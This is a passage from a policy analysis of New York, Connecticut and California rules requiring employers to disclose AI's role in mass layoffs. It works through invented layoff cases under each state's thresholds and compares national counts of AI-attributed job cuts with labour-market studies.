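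State senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted against the bill, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT for an advertisement instead of hiring someone. The bill counts only positions that someone previously filled, so this would not count if he had never employed anyone to do that work. He argued more broadly that the department could survey employers instead. A survey would be cheaper, and the New York Fed has obtained useful answers this way, but companies that had replaced many workers could decline to take part.

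Other states have chosen research over employer reports. Bloomberg Law reported in 2025 that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had ordered task forces to study AI's effect on the workforce, and that Oregon had funded university research. In Congress, the AI Workforce Impact Study Act, which the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) promoted in June, also aims to measure AI's effects on workers. Frazier suggested working with AI companies to get faster information about how businesses use AI, though those companies can't see whom their customers lay off.

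Hinchey replies to the critics that the state needs data before it can decide what to do. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, she argued that without regular figures, much of the career pipeline could disappear before the state acted. Upstate United, a business advocacy group, also supports the bill and considers it thoughtful to collect information before writing broader rules. These are good reasons to want data, but they do not show that employers' estimates will be accurate.

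Under the bill, the state would publish only totals, so a company that reported 60 lost jobs would have less reason to fear bad publicity than one that ticked the box on New York's layoff form. Every covered employer would also have to give a number, and a zero is easier to interpret than an empty box. But workers would not receive the reports, so they could not point out that their employer had left their jobs out of its count.

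The Business Council fears that even published totals could reveal trade secrets. That is unlikely when a total covers many employers, but if a county has only one hospital, the total for hospitals there is that hospital's own answer. The bill does not require the department to withhold such figures. It also does not exempt individual reports from public-records requests, although New York's records law protects trade secrets whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

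The federal bill requires confidentiality procedures for private companies but not for public ones. Since the bureau would have to publish the data behind its reports, the bill should specify whether that includes each public company's answers. Naming companies would let readers compare each company's answers with what it told investors, but it would discourage companies from reporting layoffs.

The Business Council objects to the fines and to the department's power to add questions. The 90-day grace period makes the fines a small risk for any business that eventually files. The work of filling in the report is a stronger objection, especially for smaller employers. Removing the questions about objectives, oversight and personal data would shorten the report and reduce the risk to trade secrets while keeping all the figures on jobs.

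### Whether federal law would override the state rules

The Business Council also argues that New York's reports would waste money because a federal law is likely to override them soon. The main House proposal from the summer of 2026 gives this argument little support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Grande's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (2026).

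The draft federal ban on state laws about AI model development would probably leave the layoff disclosure rules in New York, Connecticut and California in place, because they cover employers' job cuts and do not restrict how anyone develops a model. New York's annual reports would probably survive too. The ban would be more likely to affect Connecticut's whistleblower rules for companies that train the largest models. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) notes that the draft was open to revision before its formal introduction, though House Speaker Mike Johnson already backed it. A ban that also covered state laws on the use of AI would be a greater threat to the disclosure rules.

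Neither version of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act overrides state law. If Congress passed the act and Hochul signed New York's bill, a public company doing business in New York would file four federal reports and one state report each year, in addition to any layoff notices.

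## The same layoffs under the three rules

A company could make the same job cuts in New York, Connecticut and California and have to disclose AI's role in only one of those states. In each of the invented examples below, a company with more than 100 employees cuts jobs at a single site within 30 days, and the losses last more than six months. Everyone at the site works full-time and has been there for at least six months. The company sends its notices in 2027, so California's new rule applies.

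### Which layoffs require a notice

Connecticut uses the thresholds in the U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, which are 50 layoffs that make up at least 33% of a site's workforce, or 500 layoffs regardless of percentage. The New York State Senate's *Section 860-A* uses the same percentage but lowers the numbers of layoffs to 25 and 250. California's threshold is only 50 layoffs, at a site that has had at least 75 people in the past year.

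In case one, a company installs an AI customer-service system at an office of 400 people and lays off 60 of them, or 15%. California requires a notice because the layoff exceeds its threshold of 50 people. Connecticut and New York do not, because 60 is less than 33% of the office (132 people) and below their alternative thresholds of 500 and 250, respectively.

The result in case one holds only if the customer-service department keeps running, for example with 50 of its 110 agents still taking the harder calls. If the 60 people laid off were the whole department, the company would probably have closed an operating unit, so the 33% test would not apply and all three states would require a notice. A company that kept only two or three agents could expect a dispute over whether the department had really closed.

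In case two, an office of 80 people lays off 30, or 37.5%. New York requires a notice because 37.5% is above its 33% threshold and 30 is above its minimum of 25. In Connecticut the percentage is high enough, but 30 is below the federal minimum of 50. Cal-WARN covers an office of 80, but 30 layoffs are too few to require a notice.

Case three is a layoff of 140 people at an office of 400, or 35%. All three states require notice, but the layoff only narrowly meets the threshold in Connecticut and New York. If the company found other jobs for 9 of the 140, the remaining 131 would be 32.75% of the workforce, and it would not have to give notice in those two states. It would still have to give notice in California, even if it found jobs for 90 people, because the remaining 50 would be exactly at the threshold.

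The deadlines differ too. If the jobs in case three end on 30 June 2027, the company must give notice by 1 May in Connecticut and California. New York's 90-day rule, which appears in Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021), sets the deadline there at 1 April.

Spreading out the layoffs can also change the result. Suppose the company in case one lets 30 people go in March and another 30 in May. California's definition covers layoffs within any 30-day period, so neither round reaches 50, and the company no longer owes a notice in any of the three states. Federal law and the New York State Senate's *Section 860-E* combine rounds at the same site within 90 days, but 60 people would still be far short of 132.

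The 90-day rule does matter in case three. Two rounds of 70 are each 17.5% of the workforce, but together they reach 35%. The company can avoid combining them if it shows that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to get around the law. That would be hard if the same software led to both rounds, but easier if software led to the first and a lost client to the second. In the latter case, the company would have to attribute 70 layoffs to software to make its argument. If it succeeded, though, it would not have to give notice in Connecticut or New York, so it would not have to answer either state's questions about AI.

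### When AI explains only some of the losses

Now suppose that in case three, AI replaces 40 of the 140 people, and the company lays off the other 100 because sales have fallen. No court or state agency seems to have ruled on how any of the three causal tests applies to a layoff like this, so the answers depend on each test's wording and how lawyers read it.

In Connecticut, the company should answer "yes", because 40 of these layoffs are plainly related to its use of AI. Fisher Phillips says the rule requires employers to identify "any connection" between job cuts and AI adoption. The company would have a plausible case for "no" only under Scace's stricter summary, "the result of". It could then say that the layoff as a whole resulted from poor sales, but it would still have to explain why the 40 AI-related layoffs don't require a "yes".

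The company would probably have to tick the box on New York's form as well, because technology contributed to the layoffs. It could leave the box empty only if technology had to be the sole reason, a possibility that National Law Review raises but does not endorse.

California's rule is the hardest of the three to apply, because AI has to cause the mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". AI accounts for 40 of the 140 job losses here, or about 29%. That is enough if "substantial" means more than remote or trivial, as in the state's jury instructions for injury cases, but not under the workers' compensation definition of 35 to 40 percent, which would require 49 to 56 job losses. The company could also point out that the other 100 layoffs are a mass layoff on their own, so it would have owed a notice even without the AI system.

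The better reading is that the company has to disclose the 40. Lawmakers dropped the wording "in whole or primarily", so AI doesn't have to be the main cause. The enacted text also requires employers to give the number of layoffs that are "substantially due" to technology, which would add little if the rule applied only when technology explained nearly all of them. But a company could reasonably argue otherwise, at least until a court or EDD addressed the question.

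If the company does disclose, the statement about technology displacement goes at the top of the whole notice. Read literally, this means even a salesperson who lost her job because of poor sales would get a notice with that statement at the top. The company might prefer to send the two groups separate notices, but SB 951 does not address whether it can.

Layoffs caused by falling sales can also affect whether a state asks about AI. If the company laid off only the 40 people AI replaced, it would not have to give notice in any of the three states. If it laid off only the other 100 people, or 25% of the office, it would have to give notice only in California. Together the two groups pass the 33% threshold, so Connecticut and New York ask about AI. But neither state asks about the 60 people in case one, even though an AI system replaced all of them.

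The number 40 is less certain than it looks because it depends on which cause is counted first. Suppose the office has 400 agents who answer customers' calls. Sales fall, the number of calls drops by a quarter, and the company needs only 300 agents. A new AI tool then reduces the staff needed for those calls by about 13%, to 260. If the drop in sales is counted first, it accounts for 100 of the lost jobs and the tool accounts for 40.

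But the company could just as reasonably count the tool first. At the original number of calls, the tool would have eliminated about 53 of the 400 jobs, and falling sales would then account for the other 87 layoffs. This raises AI's share of the 140 layoffs from 29% to 38%, which is within the workers' compensation range. SB 951 does not set a method, so an employer that wants to avoid disclosure can choose the order that gives the lower share. In Connecticut and New York the order hardly matters, because AI contributed to the layoffs either way.

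### When AI leads to cuts but replaces no one

AI can also lead to layoffs without taking over any of the laid-off workers' tasks. Suppose the company lays off the same 140 people to pay for an AI system in another division, and nobody at their office uses it.

In California the company can send an ordinary notice, because the system has not replaced or automated anyone's position. That holds even if its chief executive has told staff they are losing their jobs because AI is expensive.

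In Connecticut the answer is probably "yes", because the company would have kept the 140 people if it had not bought the system. Scace's stricter wording might not change this, since the layoffs could be said to result from the decision to adopt AI. An employer could argue that lawmakers meant the question to identify only jobs that technology has taken over. The act does not contain that limit, but the Labor Department could add it in guidance.

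The company would have a better argument for answering "no" if it were building AI to sell. A software firm might lay off 140 salespeople to pay for computers to train a new model. Connecticut asks about the employer's "use" of AI, and developing AI as a product is not obviously a use. The firm would still have to decide whether the new product counts as "another technological change".

New York's form is harder to interpret. Buying an AI system contributed to the layoffs by using up the money for salaries. But the box is for "technological innovation or automation", and the company could reasonably think that the real cause was a budget decision. According to Gutstein and Uddin, employers that tick the box must then select which technologies "were implemented". The company has implemented AI, but in another division, so this second screen doesn't make clear whether the box applies either.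 A cautious employer would tick it, but a company could reasonably defend leaving it empty.

Suppose sales alone explain the 140 job losses, but managers use an AI tool to rank staff and help choose whom to lay off. California's test excludes this case too, but lawyers have read Connecticut's law more broadly. The Workforce Bulletin article says the duty is "not limited to" disclosing the use of technology in layoff selections, which implies that the duty covers such use. *What Employers Should Know About Connecticut's New AI Laws* (Summa, 2026) also advises employers to consider whether information from AI contributed to their layoff decisions.

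If Connecticut employers follow that advice, a company could answer "yes" even if AI took over nobody's work. This would make the answers much less useful for measuring automation. The department could avoid the problem by asking about selection tools separately.

Another New York proposal would treat the spending case differently. The "automation displacement protection act", which National Law Review described as pending in May 2026, uses the same phrase as SB 951, "in whole or in substantial part", but applies it to positions eliminated because of "the introduction or expanded use" of AI or other automated technology. The technology doesn't have to replace anyone, so a layoff to pay for a new AI system could count. The bill also seems to set no minimum number of eliminated positions, so it would cover all 60 people in case one.

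That bill would also give workers a 90-day transition period with continued employment or equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost employers up to $10,000 a day, 20 times the maximum daily penalty in New York's current WARN law. These requirements and penalties would give employers a stronger reason to dispute whether AI caused their layoffs.

### When managers expect AI to do the work later

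In the last version of case three, AI has not yet taken over any of the office's work, but managers lay off 140 people because they expect it to. Some forecasting is normal in a notice sent two or three months before the jobs end, but it is hard to say how firm the plan to use AI must be to count as a reason for the layoffs.

Suppose the company has bought a system and will start using it the day after the workers leave. California's rule fits this case well, because the company can name the functions that "will be automated" and the type of system. Connecticut's phrase "related to" is also broad enough to cover the layoffs, because they depend on a use of AI that the company has already arranged.

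New York's form fits this case less well. If Gutstein and Uddin's description reproduces the form's wording, employers have to choose among technologies that "were implemented", and this system will not be running when the company files. But the company could still tick the box and select AI, since the purchase clearly contributed to its decision and the tense of one verb would be a weak reason to leave the box empty.

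The answer is much less clear if the company has not chosen a system and only expects AI to become good enough within a year. In California, "an AI system or other automated technology" has to cause the layoff, and the notice must give the type of system that "substantially resulted in" the displacement. A company with no system would have trouble filling in that item and could argue that a forecast caused the layoffs. The workers could reply that their managers have told them their functions "will be automated." The company probably has the better argument on the text, though a court might be reluctant to let it avoid disclosure by laying people off before choosing a supplier.

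Connecticut's wording gives the company a similar argument, because hoping to use AI next year is not a "use" of AI. But a planned reorganisation around AI might be a "technological change", so the safer answer is "yes", perhaps with a sentence explaining that the company has not yet adopted a system. In New York, the company could reasonably leave the box empty, because it has not implemented anything and accounts of the form do not mention future technology.

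Forecasts can also be wrong. If the AI system fails and the company hires back 50 of the 140 people in the autumn, neither SB 951 nor Connecticut's section 26 requires it to correct its disclosure. California's published total could still include all 140 jobs. Summa's suggestion that employers draft guidance on tracking the rationale for layoffs would help. A record from the time would show whether managers had a definite plan or only a hope.

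### What a "no" means in each state

New York and Connecticut ask the question of every employer that files a notice, even if its layoffs have nothing to do with technology. A Connecticut employer that answers "no" is therefore making a statement. An empty box in New York is a weaker statement, but the person who signed the form still had the question in front of them. A California employer that decides AI was not a substantial cause adds nothing to its ordinary notice, so nobody can tell whether it considered the question.

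Suppose 100 employers in each state file notices, and 8 of them report that technology was a cause. In Connecticut, 85 of the others might answer "no" and 7 might not answer. The Labor Department could calculate that 8 of 93 employers answered "yes" and ask the other 7 to reply. In New York, the other 92 notices would have an empty box. In California, the other 92 would be ordinary notices from employers that had not used AI, employers that thought a 29% share was too small, and employers that had never heard of SB 951. EDD could not separate these groups without contacting the employers.

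An explicit "no" is also easier to challenge. If a Connecticut company answers "no" and then tells investors that AI let it cut 140 jobs, it has contradicted itself. A California company that told investors the same thing could reply that it had judged AI to be a minor cause. It never had to record that judgement, so officials would have to work out how much AI contributed.

California's approach gives better information when the employer does disclose. In the mixed version of case three, California's notice would report 40 jobs, or nothing if the company decided that 29% was not substantial. A "yes" in Connecticut or a tick in New York would apply to all 140 jobs. The best design would require every employer to answer yes or no, and those that answered "yes" to report how many jobs were affected.

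New York also requires employers to notify more local bodies than other states do, including school districts and, according to Gutstein and Uddin, localities that provide police, fire and ambulance services. But those bodies may not see the employer's answer about AI.

| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Employer with 50 full-time staff cuts 25 jobs that make up 33% of a site, or 250 jobs; or a closing costs 25 jobs | Employer with 100 full-time staff cuts 50 jobs that make up 33% of a site, or 500 jobs; or a closing costs 50 jobs (federal thresholds) | Site with 75 people in the past year lays off 50 within 30 days, closes, or moves 100 miles or more |
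| **Notice period** | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Causal test** | Technology "contributed" to the layoffs, or they are "related to" it; accounts of the form differ | "Related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change | AI or other automation caused the event "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions |
| **Details required** | A ticked box, then the technology | Whether the layoffs are related | Number, occupation and location of the jobs; functions; type of technology; statement at the top |
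| **Recipients of the AI disclosure** | Department of Labor | Labor Department | Workers, EDD, local workforce board, local elected officials |
| **Publication** | Public dashboard of notices; no specific duty to publish AI answers | Public list of notices; no duty to publish AI answers | Summary of technology notices and a quarterly statewide summary |
| **Penalty** | Up to $500 a day and back pay for failing to give notice; no clear penalty for a wrong AI answer | None specific to the AI answer; federal penalties for failing to give notice | Up to $500 a day and back pay for failing to give notice; unclear whether this covers missing AI details |
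| **Starting date** | March 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

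## Other counts of AI job losses and what layoff notices miss

No New York employer is known to have ticked the technology box, yet companies across the US increasingly blame AI for layoffs in public. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts, or 21% of the total, Giella reports, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. At the same point in 2025, the number was 54,694. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026.

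These totals cover different dates and places than New York's zero and rely on a different kind of statement, so they conflict with it less than they seem to. All three counts also leave out people companies never hired, and AI may have had its largest effect so far on hiring.

### How Challenger and Goldman count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by reason. Its *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 24 reasons, including AI and avian flu, and their figures add up exactly to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason. If the insurer in the earlier example blamed both its software and its lost client, Challenger would have to pick one or divide the jobs between them.

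Challenger counts planned job cuts, some of which may not happen for years. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Challenger also counts some workers who will accept early retirement, whom WARN notices leave out.

Part of the rise in job cuts attributed to AI may come from a change in how cuts are labeled. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) attributes 17,375 cuts in the first nine months of that year to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates" that probably included AI. In the first half of 2026, the AI category had 101,743 cuts and the technological updates category only 1,353. But relabeling cannot explain most of the rise, because the two categories together went from 37,594 cuts in nine months to 103,096 in six.

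Goldman's count similarly includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. The bank has not shown how it compiles the number (Faisal, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, 2026), but Challenger's figures allow a rough check. Challenger had recorded 71,825 AI cuts by the end of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026). Adding the 142,393 from 2026 and subtracting November's 20,992 (Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026) gives 193,226 through October. Goldman's total is about 8% higher. The two are close, but both depend on what companies say, so any exaggeration by companies would affect both.

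Both figures are also small compared with ordinary turnover in the US labour market. Monthly layoffs regularly exceed 1.5 million, according to *The Tinder-ization of the job market* (Darling, 2026). At that rate, the first eleven months of 2026 would have had about 16.5 million layoffs. Challenger's 692,510 announced cuts for all reasons would be about 4% of that total, and the AI cuts less than 1%. Most layoffs are too small or routine for companies to announce.

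### Why New York can still show zero

The dates explain a good part of the difference. New York's count of zero is well supported only up to about February 2026, and much of the national surge came later. May, June and November 2026 account for 73,600 of the year's 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI. In 2025, when employers filed most of the notices behind New York's count, companies cited AI for only about 4.5% of announced cuts.

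Even a 4.5% share of the nearly 28,300 workers covered by New York's notices would be about 1,300 jobs, or seven employers of average size, enough to expect a few ticked boxes. But AI cuts vary widely from month to month. Employers announced 37,319 of 2025's 54,836 AI cuts in October and November, and 142 in December. If a handful of very large announcements made up most of the total, far fewer than 4.5% of employers cited AI. New York might then have had only one or two ticked boxes, and zero would not be surprising.

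Geography makes the comparison even less exact. Challenger recorded 443,604 cuts in the first half of 2026, including 83,161 in California and 20,432 in New York. Technology companies, which Challenger describes as the centre of the AI cuts, announced nearly a third of the national total. Challenger also assigns cuts to either the site of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. A Seattle company's layoffs in Manhattan could therefore count towards Washington's total, although the notice would go to New York. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states in November with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Some of those jobs may well be at plants outside Ohio.

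On its loosest reading, New York's question covers any technology that contributed to a layoff, so it should produce more positive answers than a count that gives one reason per job. But Challenger's AI category seems to include companies that cut staff to pay for AI. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work. An employer that cut jobs for that reason could reasonably leave New York's box empty.

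The same layoff can appear in both records with different explanations. CME Group (2026) describes the Challenger report as based on state labour departments' data on mass layoffs. Those data often include no reason, so Challenger presumably has to rely on what the company has said publicly. If a company talks about AI to reporters but leaves the box empty on its New York notice, Challenger would count the layoff as AI-related and the state would not.

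### Whether companies exaggerate AI's role

The most direct evidence of exaggeration is the Resume.org survey, in which most hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI. In the same survey, 55% of companies expected further layoffs in 2026, and 44% of those named AI as a top driver, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a manager can emphasise AI without inventing it as a reason, for example by mentioning it before falling sales when both are true. The survey therefore shows that companies like this explanation, but it doesn't measure how many layoffs had nothing to do with AI.

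Challenger's figure for a single month is also a poor measure of how fast AI is replacing workers. AI-cited cuts fell 97%, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then jumped to 20,992 in November. Employers' ability to replace people with software did not change that much in those months. A few large announcements could produce these swings even if employers reported their reasons honestly.

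A better test is whether employment has fallen in the jobs where people use AI most. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They use data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify highly exposed occupations, then check whether wages and employment in those occupations changed after 2023 relative to the others. This design controls for fixed differences between occupations and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year. Real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, but there was no detectable effect on employment. If AI had already eliminated large numbers of jobs, the study should have detected some effect. This is consistent with the New York Fed's 2025 survey, in which very few firms reported layoffs because of AI.

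But the Apollo study has two important gaps. Its data end in 2025, before most of the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. An average for a whole occupation can also hide losses among its youngest workers if older ones keep their jobs.

Studies of young workers do find losses. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. New graduates in the most exposed majors had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A 2025 Stanford study estimated that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. Faisal reports a Stanford figure from August 2026 of about 19% for workers aged 22 to 25.

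Darling warns against reading the 16% as a count of lost jobs, because it is a relative figure. Suppose exposed employers keep 100 young workers each while the others grow from 100 to 119. Employment is then 16% lower at the exposed employers than at the others, although nobody has lost a job. Darling also cites an analysis by Will Raderman, who found that the timing of the decline in graduate employment does not match that of AI's spread.

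Goldman's economists find that, across industries, higher AI adoption is correlated with weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and with higher unemployment. The correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that AI is the cause, since industries that were already struggling might adopt AI faster to save money. In August the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

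The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled, because the studies that find an effect mostly find it in hiring and pay, while the companies accused of exaggerating were explaining layoffs. AI could be making it harder for a 23-year-old to get a first job in marketing and still be a poor explanation for why a company cut 2,000 experienced staff. On current evidence, public statements probably overstate how many people AI has already replaced, but no one knows by how much.

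In a recession, notices may instead undercount AI layoffs. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A bank might install software in 2026 that makes 100 clerks unnecessary, keep them while business is good, and lay them off when profits fall in 2028. It would probably blame the economy. Under Connecticut's "related to" wording, it should still answer "yes", but the managers filling in the notice may no longer connect the layoffs with two-year-old software.

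### Job losses that never reach a notice

Even if companies filled out every notice honestly, the notices would leave out many of the jobs that AI affects. For example, some layoffs are too small to require a notice. In November 2025, the jobs website Glassdoor warned of "forever layoffs", small cuts that companies repeat throughout the year and that rarely make the news (Fortune, 2025). The 90-day rules in federal and New York law cover some of these cuts, but only if the rounds add up to a mass layoff at one site.

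Layoff notices can also miss jobs cut through attrition. Suppose a company decides to shrink a 400-person plant by a quarter by the end of 2030 as it automates. Ordinary resignations and retirements could easily cover those 100 jobs, since the company would need to lose only roughly six a quarter over about 16 quarters. If so, it would not owe a notice in any of the three states. But if it announced the plan to investors, Challenger could count all 100 jobs at once. Buyouts produce a similar gap between notices and Challenger's count, which included 9,819 cuts through voluntary severance and buyouts in the first half of 2026.

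When AI replaces contracted work, layoff counts can miss the cause or the job loss itself. Challenger attributed 38,755 cuts in the same six months to lost contracts. If a call-centre operator loses its main client to an AI system but says only that it lost the client, its layoffs go into that category instead of the AI one. A publisher that replaces its freelance translators with AI can simply stop sending them work, so there may be no layoff to classify.

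Jobs that companies never fill could be the largest group. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US, estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would have predicted. Extended to the present, that trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

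White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. If so, the outright fall must have come largely from companies not replacing people who left, which WARN notices don't record.

The 1.5 million figure is much less certain than a headcount because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If white-collar employment had been going to grow 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain about 700,000 of the gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, so it would be a mistake to present the whole gap as jobs lost to AI.

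Their evidence on job advertisements points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. The effect is modest, but high interest rates would not obviously reduce entry-level postings only where AI is common.

RAISE US has an interest in the subject because it runs retraining programmes, with Connecticut among its first four partner states, and its corporate partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). That is a reason to look closely at its method, but not to dismiss its finding, since other researchers using different data also see weak hiring. *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (Poleg 2026) estimates that nine large software companies employed about 185,000 fewer people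 at the end of 2025 than their revenue would once have implied, a shortfall of 16%. This estimate also has a weakness, because revenue can rise faster than headcount when a company raises prices or sends work to contractors.

Entry-level postings in New York fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). This was before the state added its question about technology to layoff notices, but the question would not have captured the decline anyway, because employers don't have to file a notice when they withdraw vacancies without laying anyone off.

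Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month, or about 132,000 a year. Unlike the bank's count of 208,000, this estimate can in principle include hires that companies didn't make as well as layoffs. But it depends on a model of how many jobs there would have been without AI.

### Unemployment claims as a check on employers

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker, a joint dashboard from EDD and the California Policy Lab, uses claims for unemployment insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Because it does not rely on employers' explanations, a company cannot change the figures by leaving the AI checkbox on a layoff notice blank or by crediting AI for layoffs to impress investors.

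Claims data are most useful for comparing occupations. Suppose claims from bookkeepers rise by 20% in a year while claims from electricians, whose work AI affects much less, rise by 5%. A general slowdown would not easily explain the difference. The data also cover small layoffs. Three bookkeepers who lose their jobs at a 12-person accounting firm can all claim benefits, even though the firm is too small to have to file a Cal-WARN notice.

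But the difference between bookkeepers and electricians would not prove that AI caused it. Companies might have moved bookkeeping abroad, or construction might have had an unusually good year. An occupation that has grown by 20% will also tend to produce more claims, even if each person's risk of losing a job has not changed. Someone also has to decide which occupations AI affects, and a different ranking could give a different answer.

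Many people who lose work never appear in unemployment claims data. Some find another job before they claim, and others don't know they are eligible. Freelancers generally can't claim, and most people who resign can't either. California normally pays regular benefits for at most 26 weeks, so someone out of work for a year may no longer be counted as a current claimant.

The tracker also misses most of the people in the Burning Glass gap. Eligibility for unemployment benefits depends on recent earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim them. When a company withdraws a vacancy, that doesn't lead to a claim either. Researchers still have to rely on job postings, payroll records and surveys to measure these losses.

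From 2027, EDD can compare claims with the technology notices under SB 951. If the travel company in the earlier example reports that a chatbot will replace 65 booking agents in Sacramento, claims from travel agents there should rise about two months later, when the jobs end. If claims rise sharply and no employer has sent a technology notice, EDD will at least know which employers to ask.
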